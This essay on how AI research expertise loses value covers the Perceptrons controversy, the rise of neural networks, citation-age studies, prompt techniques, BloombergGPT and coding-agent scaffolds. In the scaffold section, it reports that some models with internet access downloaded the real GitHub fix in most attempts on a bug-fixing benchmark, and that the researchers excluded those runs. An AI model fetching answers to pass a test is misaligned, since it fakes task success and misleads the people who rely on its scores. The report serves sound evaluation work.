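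Minsky and Papert had a proof about single-layer networks, so their doubt about those was justified. Their view that extending the method to more layers would be sterile was only an opinion, and they had a stake in it. Cardon and colleagues cite an estimate that a small circle at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of ARPA and US Air Force spending on AI research from 1964 to 1974.

Historians disagree about what *Perceptrons* did. Cardon and colleagues call it an excommunication, though they think its effects probably went beyond what Minsky and Papert intended. According to the official history of the dispute, the book showed that neural networks couldn't progress and that researchers had to abandon them. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that this version prevailed because symbolic AI was becoming an established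 field, with its own funding and authorities. He finds that specialists' interpretations of the dispute varied much more, and that people rewrote the official history after neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

Papert (1988) complained that the standard account gave him a role in a "romantic story", a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and modelled on the brain, the other artificial. He admitted that he wasn't a neutral observer.

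*Perceptrons* probably did not stop neural network research by itself. Rosenblatt died in 1971, and the computers of the time could train only small networks. Symbolic AI also lost funding in the early 1970s, when the military stopped backing several of its projects, including a mobile robot at Stanford.

### Neural networks in computer vision before 2012

Reviewers of vision papers in the 2000s had better reasons for doubt than the 1988 translation reviewer gave. Slides by Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of convolutional networks, list such networks for handwriting from the late 1980s and for faces from 1993 (LeCun, 2013). For general object recognition, they list hand-designed features such as SIFT in 2005 and 2006, and convolutional networks only in 2009. Before ImageNet, collections of labelled photographs were small, which favoured methods with built-in knowledge. A reviewer in 2005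 who doubted that a network could beat SIFT on photographs was probably right at the time.

Some of the doubt about neural networks had little to do with results. Training a support vector machine reliably finds the best weights for its formula, but training a neural network has no such guarantee, and many machine learning researchers preferred methods with guarantees. That preference was defensible, but the guarantee was not evidence of which method would recognise more objects.

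The evidence began to shift around 2010. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, Jürgen Schmidhuber, another neural network pioneer, notes that a network trained on distorted copies of handwritten digits set a record that year. He takes this as a sign that faster hardware mattered more than new algorithms. Anyone who accepted that had reason to expect networks to keep improving.

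In 2012, some months before AlexNet's win, LeCun wrote to the organisers of CVPR to withdraw a paper on labelling the parts of a scene. According to his letter, the method beat the published results on three standard datasets and ran much faster than its rivals, but the reviewers criticised it for using learned features. He said he was giving up on vision conferences. If his account is accurate, the reviewers at least strongly doubted feature learning and perhaps refused to accept it. But the letter is angry and gives only his side, and CVPR rejects most submissions, so the reviewers may also have had ordinary objections. By June 2013 LeCun was back at a CVPR workshop, presenting slides that described feature learning as having "caused revolutions" in several fields.

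An anonymous vision researcher described to Cardon and colleagues the October 2012 workshop where Alex Krizhevsky presented AlexNet. The leading figures in the room objected that it was impossible, or that it wouldn't work for other kinds of recognition. One asked whether the model would still recognise an image that had moved. According to the researcher, Krizhevsky didn't understand the question, so LeCun answered for him. The researcher thought the audience cared about being able to explain why each feature was there, and now saw ten years of fine-tuning "more or less thrown out the window".

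The researcher was speaking more than five years later and embellished the story. He said the network had 100 million weights, when it had 60 million, and that Krizhevsky was "like he was 17". Still, the objections he recalled sound like firmly held doubts. They didn't last, and by 2014 hardly any contest entrants were still refusing to use neural networks.

### "Just a flash in the pan"

Google introduced the transformer in the summer of 2017. Tom McCoy told Quanta Magazine that members of his research team asked that summer whether they should look into transformers, and everyone concluded that they were "clearly just a flash in the pan". The team was too certain, though doubt was reasonable because the main evidence was good translation scores and researchers had seen many network designs come and go.

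Other researchers doubted transformers because of what they knew about language. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University recalls a workshop where one of the transformer's inventors stressed, almost teasingly, that its design used no insights from language. The academics mainly concluded that it was "all just hacks". Ray Mooney, who directs an AI laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, still thinks the transformer is conceptually the wrong model for processing language, but says he hadn't realised that such a model could do amazing things when trained on a lot of data. His expertise was in how language works, while predicting how well transformers would work depended more on knowing what happens when a network gets bigger.

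Nazneen Rajani, then Mooney's student, was in the reading group that discussed the paper. She remembers his reaction as "Meh", while the students thought it might be a turning point. This fits the idea that younger people see change coming sooner, but students could be doubters too. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at his first conference in 2022, read the survey statements about scaling and general intelligence and thought the people who believed them sounded "like nutcases".

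Christopher Potts of Stanford changed his mind about GPT-3 by running a test that could prove him wrong. In 2020 he gave it some logic questions, expecting to show his group that it had only memorised its impressive answers. After several attempts, he had to admit that it was "definitely much more than a party trick".

In 2020, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. Bender still holds this view. High scores don't settle what counts as meaning, so it would be unfair to call her position a refusal to accept the evidence. She also believes that building everything around chatbots is a dead end, but that is a forecast about technology, and the results so far have gone against it.

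### Planck's principle

The physicist Max Planck claimed that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it, not because it convinces them. If Planck's principle held in AI, an expert displaced by a new method would rarely adopt it, and the field would change about as fast as its members retired.

According to *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), studies from 1978, 1991 and 1995 found little evidence for the principle that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that scientists lose too much by ignoring a true paradigm shift, and that established scientists may have more power over ordinary research, where the merits of rival ideas are less obvious. They therefore tested a version of the principle on ordinary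 biomedical research.

"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" starts with 12,935 leading life scientists in the United States, 452 of whom died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. For each of the 452, the study takes the papers the scientist led in the last five years of life and uses a search tool to find the articles closest in subject to each one. It treats each of the resulting 3,076 clusters as a subfield. It matches these with 31,142 subfields of leading scientists who were still alive, choosing starting papers from the same journal and year with similar citations, and compares how publication changed in the two groups after the death. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the difference is the effect of losing the scientist.

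A statistical model gives each effect as a coefficient β, which converts to a percentage change using 100 × (e^β − 1). For former collaborators, β was −0.232, a fall of 20.7%.

| Articles published in the subfield | Change after the death |
|---|---|
| By everyone | +5.2% (not clearly different from zero) |
| By the scientist's former collaborators | −20.7% |
| By people who had never worked with the scientist | +8.6% |
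| By the same outsiders, counting only articles among the 1% most cited | +38% |

The total hardly changed because collaborators wrote only about 11% of the articles, so a large fall in their output offset part of a small rise in everyone else's. Similarly, grants fell 23% for collaborators and rose 12% for others. Much of the new work came from scientists who had been active in other fields. They worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on different earlier research, and most of the growth was in articles that cited nothing from the subfield.

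Azoulay and colleagues looked for signs that the leading scientists had used their power to keep others out, and mostly found none. Fewer than 1% of those who died sat on the committees that judge government grant applications, for example. Azoulay's team thinks newcomers were reluctant to challenge a famous person. However, fewer newcomers entered fields where the dead scientist's close collaborators controlled funding or journals.

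This is good evidence for biomedicine, but it applies only partly to AI. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying it to fields with a different structure, such as those where very large teams do most of the work. The leading language models now come from such teams. The subfields they studied were also small, averaging about 76 articles each at the time of the death. Most importantly, they studied change within a paradigm. The shift to neural networks in the ImageNet contest took two years, far too short a time for deaths or retirements to explain it.

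The part about outsiders applies better to AI. Most of IBM's speech group knew nothing about speech when it began, and the vision researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed complained that AlexNet's builders knew nothing about vision. Sam Bowman, now at Anthropic, says academic language researchers saw the companies that scaled up language models as outsiders. But these outsiders didn't have to wait for established researchers to die, perhaps because a public test score can embarrass a famous researcher without anyone having to confront them. Rosenblatt's death had the opposite effect to the one Planck described, because it removed the leading advocate of the approach that eventually won, and the work left the field of AI for years.

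### How many newcomers there were

A field can change without anyone changing their mind if enough new people join. Gururaja and colleagues counted 715 different authors in the main archive of language-processing research in 1980 and 17,829 in 2022, almost 25 times as many. The number grew by about 8% a year on average, but much faster towards the end.

A community growing 8% a year doubles in nine years, so its original members would make up only half of it by then even if none of them left. If a tenth of them left each year, their share would be (0.9 / 1.08)⁹, or about 19%. The 10% is invented, but the calculation shows that a new method can win a majority in a decade even if every established researcher rejects it.

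We can't tell from the author counts whether this happened, because they don't record which methods people used. They also rise when papers have more co-authors or the archive adds more workshops. Gururaja and colleagues tried to separate newcomers from leavers by counting only people with at least three papers and treating someone as gone in the year after their last one. They stopped at 2020, since someone who hasn't published for two years may still come back. The number of newcomers also rose year after year by this measure.

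Newcomers can also become defenders of the current method. One of Gururaja's interviewees said that if you try to break the paradigm "you're gonna get bad reviews, and that's fatal these days". Others worried that most reviewers are now junior researchers who haven't seen how much effort went into earlier work. Some also blamed public tests, which later converted people to neural networks so quickly, for having delayed their adoption. From the early 2000s, DARPA increasingly paid for results on yearly measurements, and several interviewees thought this held back ideas that didn't perform well immediately, including neural networks until about 2011.

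### Conversion, influx or exit

New researchers entering the field account for most of the long shift from symbolic AI to neural networks. Cardon and colleagues mapped the 100 most-cited authors in 27,656 publications mentioning artificial intelligence, linking authors who were often cited together. The map splits into two groups, with Minsky and his allies in one and LeCun and Hinton in the other. Being cited together doesn't mean that authors agree, and critics of symbolic AI such as Rodney Brooks fall in the symbolic group. But the map suggests that two communities existed side by side and one grew, rather than one turning into the other.

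Their publication counts also support this. Symbolic research led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and neural networks led from the mid-1990s. Vision conferences still rejected neural network papers after that, which doesn't contradict the counts because they cover every field in a large database, including many engineering applications.

Some researchers lost faith in symbolic AI without taking up neural networks. Two examples are Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, and Terry Winograd, whose program SHRDLU followed instructions about toy blocks. Both became prominent critics of symbolic AI's ambitions in the 1970s and 1980s.

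Cardon and colleagues argue that the change came from a controversy in which researchers redefined what their machines were for, rather than from one scientific model proving more valid than another. Their account fits 1969 much better than 2012, when two kinds of system did the same task on the same photographs and one made far fewer errors.

Conversion mattered much more in the fast changes. Zisserman's group at Oxford took up neural networks, and Bob Moore, the grammar specialist, came round to Jelinek's approach. Potts and Mooney changed their minds while running their own research groups. Because these examples include only people whose careers survived, they make conversion look more common than it was, but there are enough of them to rule out the idea that established experts in AI generally can't learn a new method.

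Departures from the field are the least well documented. Gururaja and colleagues interviewed only researchers with at least three publications and acknowledge that they may have missed those who left. The colleagues from linguistics who felt alienated and quit are known only through someone else's recollection. Mooney says one of his students considered dropping out after ChatGPT was released, believing that the most important work had moved to industry, but stayed.

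Julian Michael moved from language processing to research on making AI do what people intend. He told Quanta that language processing would become irrelevant if it didn't adapt, and that to some extent this had already happened. He still studies language models, but if he stopped publishing at language conferences, an author count would show him as having left.

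## How fast expertise lost value, and what kept it

The age of the works researchers cite is a rough guide to how long their knowledge stayed useful, which counts of authors arriving and leaving don't measure. If a field's papers mostly cite work from the last few years, its researchers probably find little use for older work. In AI, the age of cited works fell sharply during the 2010s, as neural networks took over.

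### The age of cited papers

In *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, Nguyen and Eger (2024) measured citation age in about 300,000 papers posted between 2013 and 2022 to a preprint server, a public site for papers that may not have been peer reviewed. A citation's age is the year of the citing paper minus the year of the cited one. They averaged the ages within each paper, then across all papers from the same year.

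| Mean age of cited works, in years | 2013 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | 17.6 | 8.3 | 7.2 |
| Language processing | 10.9 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 14.4 | 14.2 |
| Particle physics | 10.3 | 13.1 | 13.7 |

The average for the four AI fields fell from 12.2 years to 6.7, which Nguyen and Eger describe as roughly halving. An unusual batch of papers may have inflated the 2013 figure for general AI, since that field's average fell by more than five years in the next year alone while its number of papers halved. Without general AI, the average fell from about 10.5 years to 6.6, or 37%, and most of that drop happened before 2020.

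*Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) covers a longer period of language processing research, using about 71,500 papers. The share of citations to works at least ten years old rose to about 30% in 2014, with one dip around 2000, then fell to about 17.5% by 2021. The paper attributes the fall mainly to neural networks, and later to transformers. In the same study, citations to a typical paper peak a year after it comes out and then decline with a half-life of about four years.

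### Whether growth explains the fall

Nguyen and Eger argue that the AI field produces new papers so fast that the average age of cited work is bound to fall, and they don't think researchers are neglecting older work. Submissions to the main language-processing conference rose about fivefold, from 664 in 2013 to 3,378 in 2022.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. If authors cite every earlier paper with equal probability, and the number of papers has always grown by a share *g* each year, the mean age of a citation is about 1 / ln(1 + *g*). That is 13 years with growth of 8% a year and 5.5 years with growth of 20%, about the rate at which those submissions rose, even though no paper becomes less useful. The actual effect would have been smaller because the growth sped up only recently.

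Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, disagree. They drew a 1% sample from each of 20 fields in a database of about 240 million papers and found that many fields have begun to cite less old work. Language processing had the steepest fall, 12.8% from its peak in 2015, against 5.5% for machine learning and 2.2% for the average field. (They describe the 12.8% in one place as a fall in the share of citations older than ten years and in another as a fall in mean age.)

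To control for growth, they divided the mean age of citations by the logarithm of the number of papers. The adjusted figure for language processing still fell by 10.4%. This is a poor test of whether growth explains the fall. If growth makes citations younger, a correction should raise the figures for years with many papers, but dividing by a larger number lowers them. The adjustment should therefore make the fall bigger in a growing field, and it is unclear why the fall is smaller here.

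The timing is stronger evidence that growth in the number of papers doesn't by itself explain why citations went from getting older to getting younger. In computer science as a whole, years with more papers had older citations between 2000 and 2010 (a correlation of 0.62) and younger ones between 2010 and 2020 (−0.54). Language processing also grew before 2014, while its citations were getting older. However, online archives made old papers easier to find, which could have hidden the effect of growth in the earlier period.

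Growth in the number of researchers probably explains a good part of the fall, and the change of method probably explains its timing. The two are hard to separate because the success of neural networks attracted many of the new researchers. Citations measure only research use, one of several kinds of value, and they miss knowledge so familiar that nobody cites it, such as the need to keep test data separate from training data.

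### Figures after 2022

The fall seems to have gone further in the newest subjects. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) compares papers published in 2025 on three ways of scoring a system's output. Papers on evaluation metrics, the oldest of the three, cited works that were 5.0 years old on average. The average was 3.6 years for reward models, which supply the scores in reinforcement learning, and 3.8 years for using a language model as the judge. Some of the difference is unavoidable, since a young subject has little old literature of its own.

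In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) found that among about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences, those with industry funding cited newer work than those with no declared funding. Their data end in 2022.

Citation age is also becoming harder to interpret. According to *Citing Less Critically* (2026), language models tend to pick older works to cite than human authors do. As more researchers use them to write, the average citation age could rise without anyone reading more old papers.

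*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) used a more direct measure. It counted the papers that used each of 62 language models as a research tool, excluding those that only mentioned the model. Use of a typical model rises, peaks and declines. Models released in 2019 peaked after 4.0 years, those released in 2021 after 2.9 and those released in 2023 after 1.5. Each later release year was associated with a 27% shorter time to the peak and a 23% shorter lifespan, which the paper defines as the time that use stays above half its peak.

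The method leaves out models whose use is still rising, such as a 2023 model that won't peak until 2028. This could exaggerate the trend, though Trišović reports that it holds when she includes only models that have reached a minimum age. She concludes that specialising in any single model is "a depreciating investment". But these lifespans are for individual products. A researcher who moves to a newer model has to repeat tests and rewrite prompts, which is a much smaller change than moving from hand-designed features to neural networks.

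### Learning against obsolescence

Economists have studied the same question through pay. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, treat a career as a race between learning and obsolescence. In their model, a worker's earnings in year *t* are

*w* × (*H* + (*t* − 1)*a*) × (1 − Δ)^(*t* − 1)

Here *w* is the career's basic wage, *H* is what the worker learned in school, *a* is what they learn in each year of work, and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. The first bracket grows with experience and the second shrinks. With invented values of *H* = 10 and *a* = 1, a slow-changing career and a better-paid, fast-changing one compare like this:

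| Year of work | Slow (*w* = 1, Δ = 0.02) | Fast (*w* = 1.3, Δ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| 11 | 16.3 | 15.6 |
| 21 | 20.0 | 14.0 |

The model predicts that earnings in a fast-changing career peak after about ten years, when a year of learning no longer makes up for the skills that become obsolete that year. It also predicts that people will leave fast-changing careers, and that the fastest learners will be the most likely to leave, because what they learn stays useful longer in other careers.

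Deming and Noray measured the rate of change using 22.7 million online job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. For each occupation, they calculated the share of advertisements that listed each skill in each year, then added up the absolute changes in those shares. In a hypothetical job where Flash fell from 10% of advertisements to 1% and Python rose from 5% to 40%, the two skills would add 0.09 + 0.35 = 0.44 to the total. Computing and engineering jobs changed most, and teaching was among those that changed least. In 2019, 47% of advertisements for computing and mathematical jobs listed at least one skill that had been absent or very rare in 2007. Advertisements for technical jobs requiring twelve years' experience listed new skills about as often as those for entry-level technical jobs.

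The earnings data fit the model fairly well. Graduates in computer science and engineering earn about 45% more than other graduates early in their careers and 33% more at age 50. Their pay keeps rising, but other graduates' pay rises faster. The relative decline comes from the jobs, not the degrees. People with other degrees who work in technical jobs start about 40% ahead and lose half of that advantage within a decade, while the relative pay of computer science and engineering graduates outside technical jobs rises with age. The share of computer science and engineering graduates who work in computing and engineering jobs falls from 59% at age 26 to 41% at 50, mostly because of moves into management.

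An earlier version, *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* (2018), reported a much steeper fall, with more than half the advantage gone in ten years. It found this decline in engineering and computer science but not in mathematics, physics, chemistry or biology.

Deming and Noray also checked their findings against newspaper job advertisements from earlier decades. The rate of change in technical jobs more than doubled around 1980, when computers were spreading through offices. The extra pay of young technical workers relative to older ones rose from near zero in the mid-1970s to 24% in the mid-1980s, then fell to 8% in the late 1990s as the rate of change fell again.

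This is only indirect evidence about AI builders, who were a small part of the group. Most of them also benefited from the changes in demand, because the share of technical advertisements asking for machine learning or AI rose from 3.9% in 2007 to 20.4% in 2019. The measure misses changes within a named skill. An advertisement for "machine learning" probably meant support vector machines in 2007 and neural networks in 2019, but the study would record no change. Pay for a skill can also hold up while its usefulness falls sharply, as happened with Flash, and a move into management may be a promotion rather than an escape from outdated skills.

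### The "half-life of skills"

Popular writing on training gives much more exact figures for how fast skills lose value. 360Learning, which sells training software, defines a skill's half-life as the time it takes to lose half its value or relevance. In *The Half-Life of Skill*, Agent Lindsai puts the half-life of technical skills at about 2.5 years and presents this as an observation from practice.

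According to The Rheumatologist's *Scientometrics & the Study of Being Wrong*, the economist Fritz Machlup coined the phrase "half-life of knowledge" in 1962 for the time it takes new truths to replace half of the knowledge in a field. The article puts the half-life of an engineering degree at 35 years in the 1920s, about ten in the 1960s and about five now.

Researchers have measured half-lives, but mostly of publications. The CFA Institute (2020), an association for investment professionals, collects several estimates. A study of citations to books gave 7.5 years for psychology and 9.38 for economics. Estimates for psychology's professional specialties ranged from 7.58 to 18.37 years. A study of journal downloads defined the half-life as the median age of the articles people downloaded, and found that it was between two and five years in every field. Estimates for psychology therefore range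 from under five years to eighteen, depending on the method. None of these methods tests whether a person can still do a job with what they know.

Job advertisements offer a rough test of the claims that skills have a half-life of 2.5 or five years. A five-year half-life would mean that 81% of the skills employers wanted in 2007 had lost their use by 2019, and a 2.5-year half-life would mean 96%. But only about 16% of the 2007 advertisements for computing and mathematical jobs listed any skill that was obsolete by 2019, though the average advertisement listed about nine skills. Deming and Noray counted a skill as obsolete only if demand had fallen by at least four-fifths, so their measure misses partial losses and changes within a named skill. The gap is still too wide for either half-life to be right for technical skills in general, though either could be right for detailed knowledge of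 one version of one tool.

A half-life also implies steady decay, as in radioactive material. AI expertise has mostly lost its value in jumps.

### The cases side by side

The dates in this table show when the method that replaced the older expertise arrived. The table marks dates that rest on one participant's judgement or on a narrow group.

| Expertise | First demonstration of the new method | First clear win | Majority use | What expired | What survived |
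|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | None | None | Companies gave up the old method, about 1987–1993 | Skill with particular shells and Lisp machines | Interviewing specialists, defining categories, business rules |
| Speech: rules and templates | Early 1970s | Mid-1970s, in Jelinek's judgement | By about 1990 | Hand-written rules for sounds and grammar | Lists of speech sounds, pronunciation lexicons |
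| Translation: grammar rules | 1988 | Still mixed in 2009 | By the 2000s, in research | Rules for combining parts of a sentence | Marking up text, judging translations |
| Translation: phrase tables | 1997 design, revived in 2013 | 2015 | 2016 | Phrase tables and their rules of thumb | Parallel text, test sets, the yearly competition |
| Language tasks: a network for each | 2017 | 2018 | About 2021 | Designing a network for each task | Held-out tests, expert judgement of output |
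| Vision: hand-designed features | Late 1980s, on handwriting | 2012 | 2013–2014, among contest entrants | Fisher vectors, and SIFT for classification | Labelled photographs, geometry |
| Chess: evaluation terms | 2017 | 2017–2018 | 2020, in Stockfish | Hand-written evaluation | Alpha-beta search, automatic testing |

In vision and neural translation, the new method took about two years or less to go from a clear win to majority use, but its first demonstration came roughly two decades before that win. Specialists who waited for a clear win had very little time to retrain, while those who switched at the first demonstration would have spent much of a career on a method that didn't yet work well. The gap between demonstration and win was much shorter for language tasks, and for chess if measured from AlphaZero.

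The usual method in language processing has changed four times since 1990, an average of once every nine years. That is close to the one shift a decade assumed in the illustrative retention formula, but three of the four changes came between the mid-2010s and 2021. Four events are too few to show whether the pace has changed. The table also lists only established methods that were replaced. It leaves out the many challengers that failed, such as case-based reasoning, which many researchers took up around 1990. Including them would make established expertise look safer.

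### What stayed useful

Most of the knowledge in the last column is about the task or how to tell whether a system does it well, and very little is about how a particular system works internally.

Testing is the clearest example of expertise that kept its value, since held-out data and perplexity have both outlasted the recognisers that IBM's group used them on. Individual measures can still go out of use. Nguyen and Eger note that metrics from the early 2000s, such as BLEU, long dominated the scoring of language systems, until better ones based on neural networks quickly replaced them in the late 2010s. Knowing BLEU's quirks became less useful after that, but it still helped to understand why a score can mislead.

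Data and the skill of finding and checking it have kept their value about as well, although the amounts of data grew enormously and labels became less important once pretraining arrived.

Knowledge of optimisation, the adjusting of a system's numbers to improve its score, has a more mixed record. The statistical translators, Stockfish's automatic tuning and today's language models all rely on the general idea. A sense of when to shrink the training steps carried over from recurrent networks to transformers, but it would have been little use to someone working with a support vector machine, because training one reliably finds the best weights.

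Similarly, builders who understand how to fit a calculation to a machine have had an advantage throughout, from Deep Blue's chips to AlexNet's two graphics cards. But expertise in one kind of machine can lose its value when that machine falls out of use, as expertise in Lisp machines did.

Citations give some independent support for this pattern. Wahle and colleagues found that the engineering work cited in language-processing papers is about four years old on average, while the mathematics and linguistics cited is about thirteen years old. Part of the reason is that mathematics changes slowly and mathematics papers in general cite older work. The slow change is also why mathematical knowledge stays useful for longer.

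Knowledge that stays useful doesn't necessarily pay well, though, because so many people have it. The exceptions are the parts that are hard to teach, such as judging the quality of a new text dataset.

### Skills that came back

Some expertise lost its value and later regained it, which the retention formula doesn't allow for. The main example is skill with neural networks, which was worth little in AI during the 1970s, recovered in the late 1980s and went out of favour again among vision researchers in the 2000s. After 2012 it was the most valuable skill in the field. Wahle and colleagues cite long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network design from 1997, as an idea that researchers took up only once computers were fast enough.

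Such reversals may be fairly common on a smaller scale. Wahle and colleagues ranked papers from the 1980s by their citations in the 1990s and again by their citations in the 2000s. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.04). The study excluded papers with fewer than ten citations, so noise from rarely cited work doesn't fully explain the result. However, citation counts can also change for reasons unrelated to a paper's value.

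Neural networks lagged mostly for lack of computation and data, which both arrived later. Expertise in a method can regain its value when limits like these are removed. Expertise in phrase tables is less likely to recover, because neural translators beat them using the same parallel text, and faster computers have only widened the gap. Few people in 1995 could have told which kind of skill they had. Those who kept working on neural networks anyway, such as Hinton and LeCun, spent many years on a method that most of their colleagues in vision had good reason to avoid.

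## Which skills with language models have already expired

In most of the cases so far, expertise lost its value because a different method took over. The leading language models have kept the same basic design, a large transformer pretrained on text, since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, but some skills for working with them have still expired.

### Telling a model to think step by step

In 2022 researchers at Google showed that large language models did much better on arithmetic word problems when the prompt included a few worked examples with the steps written out, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that users had to write new examples for each kind of problem. A later version of the technique replaced the examples with an instruction to think step by step.

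The trick works because a language model writes its answer one piece at a time and predicts each piece from all the text before it, including its own. Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 12 pens and sells 5. A model that answers immediately has to produce "31" in one step. If it writes "3 × 12 = 36" first, it only has to subtract 5 from 36.

Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, measured how much asking models to show their steps improved accuracy on FinQA, a set of questions that require calculations from company reports. ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 48.6% to 63.9% and GPT-4's from 68.8% to 78.0%. Including three examples without steps in the prompt raised each model's accuracy by less than three points.

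In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. Asking such models to reason step by step is mostly redundant. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) summarises a comparison on programming tasks in which reasoning models often did as well or better with a plain request than with a structured prompt, while GPT-4o still gained from structured prompts. Worked examples have also lost most of their use in mathematics. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that they no longer made recent strong models more accurate than a bare instruction to reason, and mainly affected the format of the answer.

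The loss is less consistent in programming. Rudyk and colleagues gave 195 Python tasks to pairs of older and newer models, three times each. Adding two examples of the desired input and output raised the number of tasks solved from 82 to 90 for GPT-3.5, but only from 83 to 85 for GPT-4o. On Alibaba's Qwen models, the examples lowered the older version's score and slightly raised the newer one's. These differences amount to a few tasks, so the direction for any one model is uncertain. The instruction to think step by step slightly lowered the scores of both GPT models, so on this test it didn't help even the older one.

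Another popular technique is to tell the model it is an expert, as one of the film-review prompts did. According to Knowledge at Wharton, researchers at the business school tried this with six models on graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. It did not consistently improve the answers and sometimes made them worse.

Prompts that give the model information have stayed useful longer. The study that Rudyk and colleagues partly repeated found that examples and function signatures improved correctness the most. A signature lists the inputs the rest of a program expects a function to accept, which a model can't work out through more reasoning.

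### BloombergGPT

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg described its own language model in *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023). The model is a transformer with 50 billion weights, trained on text drawn from a collection of 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text. The financial text came from company filings, news and web pages that Bloomberg had gathered between 2007 and 2022. *FinGPT* (2023), from a rival project, estimated that training cost $2.67 million.

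Bloomberg built a specialised financial model, BloombergGPT, because small models trained only on scientific or medical text had beaten much larger general ones in those subjects. It concluded that general models could not replace specialised ones, and its first results supported this. On ConvFinQA, which asks a series of linked questions about a financial report, BloombergGPT scored 43.4%, while BLOOM, a general model more than three times its size, scored 36.3%.

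But OpenAI had released GPT-4 in the same month. Li and colleagues compared the two on public tests, along with smaller models that researchers had trained for each single task:

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Classifying headlines | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in contracts | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| ConvFinQA | 43 | 76 | 61 |

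The first three rows are F1 scores, which penalise both missed and wrong answers, and the last is accuracy. BloombergGPT's figures come from Bloomberg's paper, so the test conditions may differ, but that can't explain a gap of 33 points on ConvFinQA. Li and colleagues suggest that the general models' greater size may be the reason.

General models have kept improving on these tests. *FINESSE-Bench* (2026) reports scores of 91.9% for GPT-5.2 and 90.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ConvFinQA, about level with the 89.4% that Li and colleagues list for human experts. On FinQA, the best models score about 83%, still below the experts' 91%. The 2026 tests may have used different settings from the 2023 tests.

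Wayne Barlow, Bloomberg's head of Terminal products, told A-Team Insight that BloombergGPT "was a research model" and that none of the company's products uses it. The products run on a mix of commercial models, open models and small models that Bloomberg builds itself. That fits the right-hand column of the table, where small models beat GPT-4 at sorting headlines and finding names.

Other companies still build large finance models. *Agentar-Fin-R1* (2025), written by the developers of one such model, reports that their model beats general reasoning models such as Qwen3 on financial tests. Outside comparisons are less favorable. In *BizFinBench.v2* (2026), GPT-5 averaged 61.5% and the best finance model averaged 35.7%, below a general model of the same size. So the skill that expired was mainly the judgement that a company with good data should pretrain its own mid-sized model. Skill in fine-tuning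 a small model for one narrow job has held its value better.

### Scaffolds

A language model only produces text. To repair a program, it needs other software that runs the commands it writes, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. Developers call this software a scaffold or harness. Many added planners, search tools, automatic checks and ways of shortening conversations too long for the model to process.

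Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, compared elaborate scaffolds with mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. The tests consist of real bugs in public software, and the gains are in percentage points of bugs fixed:

| Scaffold and test | Gain with the weaker model | Gain with the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, SWE-bench Verified | 13.6 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 5.5 (Claude 4 Sonnet) |
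| SWE-agent, SWE-bench Verified | 9.6 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 4.1 (Claude 4 Sonnet) |
| OpenCode, SWE-bench Pro | 6.0 (Qwen3-Max) | 2.7 (Qwen3.7-Max) |

The first two rows come from a public leaderboard, and the last comes from the team's own runs on 300 bugs. Among DeepSeek's models, OpenCode helped the middling ones most and made almost no difference to the strongest (34.3% against 33.7%).

Some of the differences between scaffolds may be chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite a study in which ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. They therefore ran seven models in three scaffolds (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent) and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest bugs, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. On a larger set, which had enough tasks to bound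 the differences, eight of twelve were within 5 points. Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 95.1% of the bugs when run in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes, and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent.

In Liu and Han's early runs, the models had internet access, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real repair from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. Leaderboard figures may come from tests without this safeguard.

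METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, reached a similar result on its own tasks. METR (2026) compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop of acting and observing the result, using Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of random resamples of the data, so neither was clearly better. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex scaffold beat METR's own scaffold in only 14.5% of resamples. METR notes that people normally use these products interactively, so a test without a user may underestimate them.

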